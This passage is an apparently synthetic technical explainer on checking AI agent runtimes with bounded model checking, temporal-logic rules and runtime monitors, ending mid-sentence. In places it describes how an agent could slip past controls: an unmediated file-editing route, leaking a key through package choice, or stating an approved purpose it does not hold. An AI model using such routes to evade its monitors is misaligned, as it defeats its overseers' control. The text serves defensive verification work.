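# Bounded model checking and runtime assertions for safety invariants in AI agent systems

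## AI agents, safety invariants and two kinds of check

Bounded model checking and runtime assertions are two methods for checking whether a program follows a rule. Bounded model checking automatically searches, before the program goes into use, for any run of limited length that breaks the rule. A runtime assertion is a condition that the program evaluates as it runs. If the condition fails, the program blocks or changes its next step. Engineers have long used both methods on ordinary software, and more recently on AI agents, which write code, run commands and send messages with little supervision. Two kinds of rule matter a good deal for such agents: rules about what the agent can reach, such as "write only inside this directory", and rules about records, such as "log every action before doing it".

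### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to do something outside the model, such as run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program has to carry out these calls. This program is the agent runtime, which many engineers call the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run the command `ls` and report the output. If it returns a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the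 model returns a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

Both kinds of check depend on the gap in this loop between the request and its execution. A tool call reaches the runtime as data (for the Codex shell tool, a command, a working directory and a time limit), and nothing happens to the machine until the runtime acts on that data. The runtime can execute the call, refuse it or ask a person to decide. In *Agentao*, Jin and Jiao (2026) build a runtime around this gap, in which the model proposes actions and the host program authorises them, though they claim no formal guarantee for it. The policy is the set of machine-readable rules that determine which actions the runtime allows. The audit log is the runtime's record of those actions, which a person can inspect afterwards.

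### A coding agent with three rules

Take a coding agent that fixes bugs in a software project. Its owner sets three rules:

- The agent may write files only under the directory `/work`.
- It may contact only one approved network host, a server that supplies software packages.
- The runtime must hold a durable log record of every action before executing it.

"Durable" means that the record survives a crash or a power cut. A line still waiting in memory does not count.

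The first two rules describe a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach. Commercial products ship similar sandboxes. Anthropic documents one for its coding agent Claude Code, in which the operating system blocks forbidden operations. By default, sandboxed shell commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. Network traffic goes through a proxy, which Anthropic describes as a server outside the sandbox that restricts the domains a process can connect to. The example's rules are stricter, mainly to keep the reasoning short. They allow no temporary directory and no prompt offering to add a second host.

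Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it under separate permission rules, and some other components, such as local servers for add-on tools, run with the user's full access. Someone who reads "the agent may write only under `/work`" will probably assume that the rule covers every route to the disk. A check that every relevant action must pass through is said to provide complete mediation. Without complete mediation, even a correct check on one route may provide little assurance about the agent's behavior as a whole.

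A trace is the time-ordered sequence of events in one run of the system. Here is a short one, in which the coding agent runs the project's tests:

1. The model returns a tool call to run the tests.
2. The runtime saves a log record of the call to disk.
3. The runtime starts the tests.
4. The tests write `/work/results.txt` and finish.
5. The runtime appends the output to the prompt.

This trace obeys all three rules. Swapping the second and third events would break the logging rule as soon as the tests start, and saving the record a moment later would not repair the violation. Changing the path in the fourth event to `/etc/hosts`, a system file, would break the first rule, even though the tool call ("run the tests") would look the same. One tool call can set off thousands of events, so checking the text of the call is different from checking its effects.

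### Safety and liveness

All three rules are safety invariants. They must hold at every moment of every run, so any violation shows up in a finite trace. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined an assertion as a logical function of the program's state, meaning the values of its variables and the point each process has reached. An assertion is invariant if it is always true during execution. His worked example was a buffer between two processes, where the number of waiting messages must never fall below zero or exceed the buffer's capacity.

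The write rule has the same form as Lamport's buffer example. The logging rule concerns the order of two events, but it can also be written as an invariant if the state includes both the log and a list of the actions executed so far. The invariant is that every action on the list has its own record in the log.

Lamport also divided the properties to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For the coding agent, "the agent never writes outside `/work`" is a safety property, and "every tool call eventually gets an answer, either a result or a refusal" is a liveness property. This technical sense of safety is narrower than the "safety" in AI safety. It covers anything the owner chooses to forbid, harmful or not, provided that a violation occurs at a definite moment.

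Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined the distinction between safety and liveness in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. For a safety property, every execution that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property.

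A program watching the coding agent can identify the exact event at which a write landed outside `/work`, but it can never identify the event at which "eventually gets an answer" failed, because the answer might still come. The usual solution is to add a deadline. "Gets an answer within sixty seconds" is a safety property, because it has been violated once sixty seconds pass without an answer.

Safety alone is also easy to satisfy. A runtime that refuses every tool call satisfies all three of the owner's rules but is useless, and only a liveness requirement rules it out. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, although one of the two may be trivial. For example, "Log the action, then do it" combines a safety property, which forbids doing the action before logging it, with a liveness property, which requires that the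 action get done.

### Searching every run and watching one

Model checking starts with a rule and a simplified description of a system, given as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A program called a model checker determines whether every run of the described system obeys the rule. If some run does not, the checker returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps ending in the violation. The "model" in "model checking" is the description of the system, not the language model.

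Bounded model checking searches only runs of at most *k* steps, where *k* is the bound. Some tools work directly on program code. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) lists CBMC for C, Kani for Rust and JBMC for Java bytecode, each of which returns either a counterexample or a proof that holds up to the bound.

Suppose the coding agent's runtime can write to disk through a shell tool or a file-editing tool, but its programmer put the path check only in the shell tool. Engineers who test only the shell tool will see the runtime refuse every forbidden write. A search over all runs finds the mistake with a counterexample one tool call long, in which the model requests an edit to a file in the user's home directory and the runtime performs it.

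A tester might have thought of that case too, but nobody tests every sequence of requests. Even if the runtime distinguishes only five kinds of request, ten requests in a row can come in 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, different sequences. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) made a related complaint about "tiger teams", groups that tested computer systems by trying to break into them. Such a team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown. A completed search up to *k* steps supports the stronger conclusion that the system as described has no violation within *k* steps. That conclusion may not hold for the real machine, which may do something the description omits.

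Runtime assertions check only the run in progress. The programmer places a condition at some point in the runtime's code. For example, an assertion just before a tool call can check that the call has been recorded on disk and block it if it hasn't. Some rules also depend on earlier events, such as a rule that the agent may not use the network after reading a password file. For these rules the runtime needs a monitor, a component that observes events, keeps the history a rule needs and gives a verdict on each event.

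Assertions and monitors work on the real program, so they need neither a bound nor a separate description of the system. However, they detect a fault only when a run reaches it, possibly three hours into a task. An assertion also covers only the place where somebody put it. In the runtime with two routes to the disk, an assertion in the shell route does not cover the file-editing tool.

One can also check a trace after the run ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), classifies this as a separate stage of verification, useful for auditing but too late to prevent harm. For the coding agent, an audit log that satisfies the third rule makes this check possible after a crash.

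### Why the checks apply to the program around the model

Engineers apply these checks to the runtime, the sandbox and the policy. The checks do not examine the language model's weights (the numbers set during training) and are not meant to determine what the model intends.

The runtime is a program with definite instructions, so an engineer can work out what it does with any given input. Nobody can list in advance which tool calls the model will make, because it produces them by sampling text in response to a prompt. By the middle of a task, that prompt contains files, web pages and command output that strangers may have written. Some of that text may be a prompt injection, an instruction planted to redirect the agent.

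If the runtime upholds the write rule for every possible sequence of tool calls, it upholds the rule for whichever sequence the model produces, whether a bad call came from an error, an injection or something more malicious. This argument still holds if the model changes, whereas evidence that one model behaves well may not apply to another. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) takes this approach by assuming that agents may produce arbitrary proposals. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for coding agents, similarly treats the language model as untrusted and assumes that an adversary can issue any terminal command through it.

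Bolin explains that Codex places a message in the prompt describing the sandbox's file permissions and network access. This presumably prevents some futile attempts, but the actual blocking has to happen in code. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

A guarantee that doesn't rely on trusting the model still relies on other components. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Sistla and colleagues include the core of the operating system, the layer that traces the requests programs make to it, the temporary filesystem, the network proxy, their own code for inferring what a command did, and the proof tool with its compiler and runtime. A fault in one of these components could void the guarantee, however carefully the owner wrote the policy.

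The rules also cover only what the runtime can observe. An agent obeys all three rules if it saves a subtly broken encryption routine to `/work/crypto.py` after the runtime has logged the write, and contacts no host. Sistla and colleagues exclude purely semantic attacks, whose harm lies in the meaning of what the agent does, from their monitor's scope because such attacks violate no rule about how data moves through the system. Catching them requires another method, such as reviewing the code.

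### Origins

Anderson's 1972 study set out the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson assumed that malicious users could run arbitrary programs on shared military computers, and almost the same assumption applies to an untrusted agent. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France developed model checking in the early 1980s. In 1999, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. It turns the question of whether a counterexample of length *k* exists into a logical formula for a solver. Researchers began applying model checking and runtime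 monitoring to language-model agents in about 2025. Dantas and colleagues searched for work published from 2022 onwards, and every study of either method in their main collection is from 2025 or 2026. The date is approximate because a repeat of their search found eligible papers that the first had missed, including one from mid-2024.

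## Writing sandbox and logging rules as formal properties

The coding agent's owner wrote the rules in English, but model checkers and monitors need formulas with one definite meaning on any trace. Engineers usually write these formulas in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic.

Suppose the owner also adds a fourth rule: once the agent has read a secret, such as a private key, it may send nothing over the network. In temporal logic the four rules are:

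- Write rule: `G (write(p) → p ∈ W)`
- Host rule: `G (send(h) → h ∈ A)`
- Secret rule: `G (send(h) → ¬ O read_secret)`
- Logging rule: `∀c G (execute(c) → O durable(c))`

`G` ("globally") means that what follows holds at every event in the trace. The arrow means "if … then", `∈` means "is in" and `¬` means "not". `W` is the set of files under `/work`, and `A` is the set of approved hosts, which has one member. So the write rule reads "always, if the agent writes to p, then p is in W". It applies to every file p, and events that are not writes satisfy it automatically. Here p must stand for the file itself rather than its path string, since `/work/../etc/hosts` begins with `/work` but leads outside it.

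`O` ("once") means that something was true at an earlier event. Textbooks often let `O` include the current event, but these formulas do not. `∀c` means "for every call c", so the logging rule reads "for every call c, it is always true that if the runtime executes c, then a record of c was durable at an earlier event".

One can also write the secret rule without `O` by numbering the events. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) does this for a similar policy, which forbids a system from writing to the network after reading from a file. A trace obeys the policy if it has no positions i < j where event i is a file read and event j is a network write.

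A program with no memory could enforce the write and host rules, because they depend only on the current event. The secret and logging rules also depend on earlier events. For example, a download from the package server is allowed before the agent reads the key and forbidden afterwards, even if the two requests are identical.

### Violations that nothing can repair

Every violation of a safety property starts with a finite sequence of events that no continuation can repair. Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call this sequence a "bad prefix" in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*. All four rules have bad prefixes because each has the form "always φ", where φ concerns only the current event and the past. Once φ fails, no later event can undo the violation.

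| Rule | A shortest bad prefix | What the checker must keep from earlier events |
|---|---|---|
| Write | write to `/etc/hosts` | nothing |
| Host | send to an unapproved host | nothing |
| Secret | read the key, then send to the package server | whether the agent has read a secret |
| Logging | execute call 1 | which calls have a durable record |

Reading the key is not a bad prefix by itself, since the agent might never use the network again.

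The liveness rule "every tool call eventually gets an answer" has no bad prefix, since a missing answer can always arrive later. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, a monitor that blocks a tool call only when the violation is permanent. If the session ends with the answer still missing, the final verdict is a failure.

Bad prefixes also make model checking easier. To refute a general temporal property, a checker has to look for an infinite run, in practice a loop that the system can repeat forever. For a safety property, Kupferman and Vardi replace this with a search for a reachable bad state, which gives the engineer a finite error trace that is usually easier to understand.

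### Turning the past into part of the state

A history variable is an extra variable that stores what a rule needs from earlier events. The secret rule needs one Boolean variable, `tainted`, which starts as false, becomes true when the agent reads a secret and never changes back. The rule becomes `G (send(h) → ¬ tainted)`. The logging rule needs a set `D`, which starts empty and gains `c` when a record of call `c` becomes durable. That rule becomes `G (execute(c) → c ∈ D)`. Both formulas now concern only the current event and state, so a tool that can check the write rule can check them too.

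Kupferman and Vardi do the same thing for formulas in general. They convert the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the trace, run it alongside the system, and check whether it can reach a state that signals a bad prefix. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix can need on the order of 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> states for a formula of length n. In practice, catching at least one bad prefix of each violating run is enough, and for naturally written formulas this avoids the extra blow-up. The owner's rules are simple enough that their automata stay far below that size.

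Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, decides each request separately and keeps no state between requests, so it can't maintain history variables such as `tainted`. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), which translates agent instructions into Cedar, lists this as a limitation for workflows that depend on the order of actions. As a partial remedy, the runtime can maintain `tainted` and attach its value to every request. Cedar can then test it like any other field, but the runtime code that updates it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

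### Small errors in wording

Suppose an engineer writes the logging rule as "before any execution, some record is durable". This permits the trace "record 1 durable, execute call 1, execute call 2", because a single durable record satisfies the rule for every later execution. The correct formula uses the same c on both sides of the arrow.

The rule language in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can express this kind of matching. In the paper's retail example, the agent must look up a customer's identity before opening an order, and that identity must match the order's owner. Without the second condition, a customer could identify themselves honestly and then read a stranger's order.

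The variable c should also stand for a particular request with a unique identifier, not for the text of a command. If it stood for the text, one record of `rm results.txt` would satisfy the rule for every later use of that command, but the owner wanted a record of every action.

Replacing "durable" with "written" is another easy mistake. The formula then accepts a record that is still in memory when the call runs, and a power cut can erase that record.

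Because the secret rule checks only for earlier reads, it can miss a leak when the trace has one event per tool call. If one shell command reads a key file and uploads it, the read and the send are the same event, so no secret was read earlier and the formula permits the upload. With one event per operation, the read comes before the send, and the formula forbids the send. The engineer can either record these finer events or let `O` include the current event. The logging rule needs the strict `O`, which excludes the current event, because the record must be durable before execution.

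Exceptions are perhaps the hardest part to get right by inspection. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) give an example in which finance managers may pay invoices only during business hours and only with approval, though requests from the corporate network are exempt from the approval condition. The correct condition is "business hours, and (approved invoice or corporate network)". Writing the network exception as a separate permission is also valid Cedar, but it gives "(business hours and approved invoice), or corporate network", which lets a manager in the office pay any invoice at midnight.

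### What a rule about one trace cannot express

Suppose the agent reads a private key, then downloads package A if the key's first bit is 0 and package B if it is 1. Each trace shows an ordinary download from the approved server. We can detect the leak only if we compare two runs with different keys and find that their network traffic also differs.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Their leading example is noninterference, which requires that removing the commands of users with high clearance doesn't change what users with low clearance observe. A trace is acceptable only if the system can also produce a matching trace without those commands. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty.

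The owner's rule about secrets stops the leak in the example by blocking all traffic after the agent reads the key, but it would also keep an agent with a good reason to use the key from downloading anything for the rest of the session. Practical systems often use labels instead. They mark the key's contents as secret, copy the mark to any data computed from them, and refuse to send marked data. This is also a single-trace rule, with the labels as history variables, and it only approximates secrecy. A test report may carry the label even though it reveals nothing about the key, and a package name that the agent chose because of the key may lack it, since no data passed from the key into the name. When a language model makes the choice, there is no code to inspect for such influence, so a cautious system has to label everything the model produces after the key enters its prompt.

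Strict secrecy also differs from the four rules in that proving it for every possible sequence of tool calls does not prove it for a particular model. Clarkson and Schneider show that this inference can fail for hyperproperties. For example, a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy "possible outputs are independent of secrets". A system that always outputs the secret bit does only what the first system may do, yet it violates the policy. An engineer who models the agent as able to do anything could therefore prove this kind of secrecy and still deploy an agent that leaks the secret.

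A stricter definition, observational determinism, avoids the problem. It requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. However, an agent that samples its actions at random will rarely meet this requirement, whether or not its actions depend on a secret.

"Do nothing harmful" fails for a different reason. It can be written as `G ¬ harmful`, but there is no agreed test for which events are harmful. Deleting a file may be routine cleanup or may destroy the only copy of someone's work. ContrAgent's predicates have to be deterministic tests of the tool call, the session state and a fixed parameter, so they suit a limit on refunds much better than a ban on harm. One of the rules that Mondl and colleagues generated for a medical-records agent is named for the requirement that the purpose be patient care. Cedar receives only the request and the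 facts attached to it, so such a rule can test a stated purpose, but an agent with another purpose can state the approved one.

### Translating English into formulas

Few owners can write temporal logic, so they might have a language model translate their rules into it. Dantas and colleagues point out that if the translation is wrong, a model checker can still find no violations, which gives false assurance.

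The best-known evidence concerns planning problems, which have a starting arrangement and a goal, such as a particular stack of blocks. In *Planetarium* (2024), Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues asked models to translate descriptions of such problems into a formal planning language, then used an algorithm to check whether each translation was equivalent to the correct one. GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but correct in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model was correct in 34.2%. These are old models, and many of the errors were specific to the planning language, such as declaring object types in domains that had none, so I would not read the figures as an error rate for agent policies today.

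Newer measurements on access policies show a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 English requirements to translate into Cedar, with one attempt each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.87% of the requirements and a correct policy for 33.60%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% and 30.67%. The best model that Zhou and colleagues trained for the task wrote a correct policy for 48.00%. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every check in a plan. Some checks cap the access a policy may grant, and others list access it must grant. The frontier models passed around 70% of the individual checks, so many failures were partial. An automatic pipeline generated the plans, and people and language models reviewed only a sample, so some policies marked wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous requirements.

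Results for temporal logic depend on the task. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated random formulas, turned them into English and asked models to recover them. Claude Opus 4.7 returned an equivalent formula 67.69% of the time and GPT-5.5 62.78%. Accuracy was lower for larger formulas and for more deeply nested temporal operators, which is mildly encouraging for rules as short as the owner's. But these sentences used placeholders such as "prop_1", and when the researchers replaced them with instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48.37%. An owner's rule also needs this extra step, because someone has to connect "secret" and "durable" to events that the runtime can observe. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which also tests translation in context, reports that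 its own system produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time and an equivalent formula 27.8% of the time.

Averages also hide large differences between requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) covers 15 requirements and six models. Every model translated two of the requirements correctly on every attempt, but only two models produced a correct formula for the hardest one in five attempts.

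Some much better results come from weaker tests. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for a retail agent. With either these rules or hand-written ones, the agent reached 100% conformance and completed 42.11% of tasks within policy. Equal scores on one benchmark do not show that the two sets of rules are equivalent, and the generated rules tended to include extra checks. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) reports that 95.3% of its accepted policies compiled, and that the policies passed 82.2% of positive tests and 98.9% of negative ones. If the negative tests are requests that the policy should refuse, a policy that refuses everything would pass them all.

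The same doubt applies to the evaluation by Mondl and colleagues. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the source policy's 88 rules by hand, and the generated Cedar policy covered more. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, with the agent using its default tools, the policy blocked all 89 runs that attempted to write to a medical record. Mondl and colleagues treat this as evidence of coverage, and it may be, since many of the blocks came from a rule requiring confirmation before a write. But a policy that banned all writes would also have blocked all 89 runs.

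When Zhou and colleagues showed one of their trained models the checks it had failed, with example requests that its policy handled wrongly, its success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00%. Telling it only that it had failed raised the rate by about two points. This method requires a correct set of checks, which is itself a formal specification. Bayat and colleagues instead translate the formula back into English using fixed grammatical rules and ask the user to confirm it. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a fixed template, and an ordinary compiler builds the policy from it.

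An owner who can't read formulas can still judge short traces. The trace "record 1 durable, execute call 1, execute call 2" is a useful test for the logging rule because a correct formula rejects it, while the "some record" version accepts it.

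## How bounded model checking searches for a violation

A bounded model checker tests whether a system can break a rule within k steps by writing the question as one logical formula and passing it to a solver. Any assignment of values that makes the formula true describes a run that breaks the rule. If no assignment makes it true, the system cannot break the rule within k steps.

### The formula

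Let `I(s)` be true when s is a possible initial state, and let `P(s)` be true when s obeys the rule. The transition relation `T(s, s′)` is true when the system can move from s to s′ in one step. For a rule of the form "always P", Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005), in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, give this formula:

`I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))`

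Here `∧` means "and" and `∨` means "or". The first part makes the run start in an initial state, the k copies of T make each state follow from the one before, and the last bracket requires the rule to fail in at least one state. The solver searches for values of the states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy the formula. Each extra step adds a copy of T, so the formula grows roughly in proportion to k, even if the number of possible runs grows exponentially. Solving time can still grow very fast.

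The formula assumes that every state has a next state. If a state had none, a run could break the rule at step 3 and then get stuck, and a checker using a bound of 10 would miss the violation because the run is shorter than ten steps. Engineers usually start at bound 0 and raise it one step at a time, which catches such runs anyway.

### A gateway that forgets to reset a flag

Suppose the coding agent's tool calls pass through a small gateway in the runtime, which handles one call at a time. The gateway has three flags: p (a call is pending), b (a record is in the memory buffer) and d (a record is durable). It also has two counters, D for durable records and E for executed actions. D is a number here, not the set of calls it stood for earlier. Everything starts at zero, and the gateway can take four kinds of step:

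| Step | Requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | p = 0 | sets p to 1 |
| Append | p = 1 and b = 0 | sets b to 1 |
| Flush | b = 1 | adds 1 to D, sets d to 1 and b to 0 |
| Execute | p = 1 and d = 1 | adds 1 to E, sets p to 0 |

The rule, E ≤ D, is that the gateway must never have executed more actions than it has durable records. The programmer has made a mistake, because Execute should also set d back to 0.

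The transition relation is "Accept or Append or Flush or Execute", with each step written as a condition on the old and new values. Execute becomes:

`p = 1 ∧ d = 1 ∧ E′ = E + 1 ∧ p′ = 0 ∧ b′ = b ∧ d′ = d ∧ D′ = D`

The last three conditions specify what stays the same. Without `D′ = D`, the solver could give D any value after each execution. The condition `d′ = d` encodes the programmer's mistake.

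Bounds 0 to 5 give formulas that no assignment can satisfy. The first execution needs a flush, so D is at least 1 by then, and breaking the rule takes at least two executions. Two executions need two accepts, and the flush needs an append, which makes six steps in total. At bound 6 the solver finds an assignment, and the checker prints it as a counterexample:

| Number | Step | p | b | d | D | E |
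|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Accept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Append | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Flush | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Execute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Accept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Execute | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The flag d is still 1 from the first call when the second arrives, so the gateway executes the second call without recording it. A test that sent only one call would have passed.

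### How the solver finds the run

A SAT (satisfiability) solver works on true-or-false variables, so the checker has to encode the counters as bits. With 8-bit counters, each gateway state takes 19 bits, so the seven states at bound 6 take 133. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts arithmetic such as `E′ = E + 1` directly.

*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes how most SAT solvers work. The solver first rewrites the formula as a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its parts to be true. It then guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If one clause is "not x or y", guessing that x is true forces y to be true. If another clause is "not x or not y", the same guess also forces y to be false, which is a contradiction, so the solver goes back and makes x false. This rules out every assignment in which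 x is true without trying each one. Modern solvers also save the cause of each contradiction as a new clause, so they don't repeat the same combination of values.

In the gateway at bound 6, the starting values force the first three steps to be Accept, Append and Flush. The fourth can be Append or Execute. A run that appends again here cannot break the rule by step 6, so a solver that guessed Append would reach a contradiction and switch to Execute. In practice the solver guesses individual bits in an order set by its heuristics, so its search may be very different, but the answer is the same.

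The faulty gateway has only six runs of six steps, so a person could list them all. Solvers are more useful when there are too many inputs to list. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's implementation of QUIC, a network protocol. One function calculates how many bytes of data fit into a packet. A fuzzer, which runs code on large numbers of generated inputs, executed the test 16,777,216 times without a failure. Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. The failure occurred near the point where the length field grows from one byte to two, and nothing guided the fuzzer towards that small region.

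Longer runs are harder to search. In the hardware experiments that Biere and colleagues collected, solvers usually could not reach bugs more than 80 steps deep in a reasonable time, although engineers at Compaq reached a depth of 144 in a processor's memory system in about three hours. Solvers have improved a lot since 2003, so these numbers are out of date, but depth is still a reason to look for proofs that don't require a long search.

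### Proving the repaired gateway for runs of any length

The fix is to make Execute set d to 0. The checker now finds no violation at bound 6 or bound 60, but this alone does not rule out one at step 61. To cover runs of any length, we need an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves.

E ≤ D is true in every state that the repaired gateway can reach, but it is not inductive. From the state p = 1, b = 0, d = 1, D = 0, E = 0, which satisfies E ≤ D, Execute sets E to 1 and leaves D at 0. The gateway can never reach this state, since d cannot be 1 before the first flush, but the induction step covers every state that satisfies the property, reachable or not.

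The solution is to prove something stronger, E + d ≤ D. Here d stands for a durable record that the gateway has not yet used to justify an execution. The proof goes as follows:

- At the start, 0 + 0 ≤ 0.
- Accept and Append do not change E, d or D.
- Flush adds 1 to D and raises d by at most 1.
- Execute adds 1 to E and lowers d from 1 to 0, so the sum stays the same.

Since d is never negative, E + d ≤ D implies E ≤ D. The repaired gateway therefore satisfies the rule in every run, however long. A solver can check each part of this proof with a formula containing at most one copy of T.

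In the faulty gateway, Execute leaves d at 1, so it raises E + d by 1 and does not preserve the stronger property, E + d ≤ D. A bounded search for violations of that property would have found the mistake at step 4, two steps before the original rule failed.

This is a proof of E ≤ D, which is weaker than the owner's logging rule. E ≤ D compares two totals, whereas the logging rule requires each executed call to have its own record. The repaired gateway can still break the logging rule in eight steps: accept call 1, append, flush, append again, execute, accept call 2, flush, execute. Both records belong to call 1, and call 2 runs without one, although the totals are two and two. If the engineer had written the rule with call identifiers, a bounded check would have returned this trace at bound 8. Allowing Append only when d = 0 fixes it, because the gateway then has to go through Accept, Append,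 Flush and Execute in that order for each call. (This model has no crashes, which make the logging rule much harder to uphold.)

Someone also has to come up with E + d ≤ D. Biere and colleagues wrote in 2003 that people typically found such properties by hand. The IC3 algorithm now searches for them automatically. Gurfinkel and Ivrii explain in *K-Induction without Unrolling* that IC3 looks for possible predecessors of a bad state, learns facts that exclude them, and combines these facts into an inductive invariant that implies the rule. It reasons about one step at a time, so it never builds a long formula.

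### Induction from several steps

Another option is k-induction, which keeps the original rule but assumes more about the past. It assumes that the rule holds in k consecutive states, rather than just one as in ordinary induction, and proves that it holds in the next. It also needs a base case, a bounded search showing that the first k states obey the rule. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes the method and applies it to hardware.

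For the repaired gateway, four consecutive good states are enough to prove E ≤ D, but three are not. With three, the solver can start from the unreachable state p = 0, b = 0, d = 1, D = 0, E = 0 and take the steps Accept, Append and Execute, which break the rule in the fourth state. Just before any violation, d must be 1 and E must equal D. Flush cannot have led there from a good state, because D would have been smaller than E before the flush, and Execute sets d to 0. That leaves Accept and Append, each of which can happen at most once before Flush or Execute has to reset its flag. The solver therefore cannot find four consecutive good states followed by a violation. Together with a search at bound 3, which covers the first four states, this proves E ≤ D for runs of any length without needing E + d ≤ D.

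Small changes to the system can break this proof. Suppose we add a clock, with a Tick step that is always available and changes nothing else. The solver can now choose a path that starts from an unreachable state with p = 1, d = 1 and E = D, takes any number of Tick steps, and then executes. The rule is still true, but k-induction fails for every k. The invariant E + d ≤ D is still inductive, since Tick doesn't affect it.

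Sheeran and colleagues solve part of this problem by considering only runs that never repeat a state. This restriction doesn't miss any reachable bad state, because each one can be reached without repeating a state. It also makes k-induction complete for finite systems, meaning that if the rule is true, some k will prove it. But the formula has to compare every pair of states in the run, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the run's length. The restriction would hardly help in the gateway, because every tick produces a new state until the clock wraps around.

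The same problem often arises in software. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives a program whose induction step fails at every k unless an extra invariant rules out the unreachable states. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) describes adding such invariants as standard practice. These proofs also depend on the tool treating the starting state as arbitrary. The 2015 paper describes a case in which the induction step did not give one variable an arbitrary value, and the tool wrongly reported that the program was safe.

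### How large a bound is enough

For a finite system, a long enough bounded search that finds no counterexample proves that the system satisfies the rule. Clarke and colleagues call a sufficient search length a completeness threshold. For "always P", the number of steps the system needs to reach all its reachable states is enough, because any reachable state that violates P will appear within that many steps.

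We can calculate this number for the repaired gateway. Each durable record takes two steps, an append and a flush, and each execution takes two, an accept and an execute. A pending call or a buffered record adds one more step. Every run to a state with D durable records, E executions, p pending calls and b buffered records therefore has exactly 2D + 2E + p + b steps. If the gateway stops flushing after m records, the state that takes longest to reach has D = E = m and p = b = 1, so the threshold is 4m + 2. For 1,000 records, this is 4,002 steps. If the only limit is the size of a 32-bit counter, it is about 17 billion, and if the counters are unbounded, there is no finite threshold. Induction proved the same rule by checking a single step.

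Most systems are less regular, and Clarke and colleagues point out that finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the rule. Tools can instead use an overestimate, such as the length of the longest run that never repeats a state, but this can be much too large. If a system has 1,000 states and can move from any state to any other, it can reach every state in one step, but its longest run without a repeated state has 999 steps. The threshold can also grow exponentially with the number of bits in the state.

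Some thresholds are small. Biere and colleagues cite an analysis of hardware designs which found that many could reach all their states in as few as 20 steps. An agent runtime with counters and a growing log is unlikely to have such a small threshold unless the model is simplified first.

### Checking program code

The gateway above is a description that an engineer wrote by hand, and the real code may differ from it. CBMC and Kani avoid this problem by building the formula from the code. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, explain how CBMC does it:

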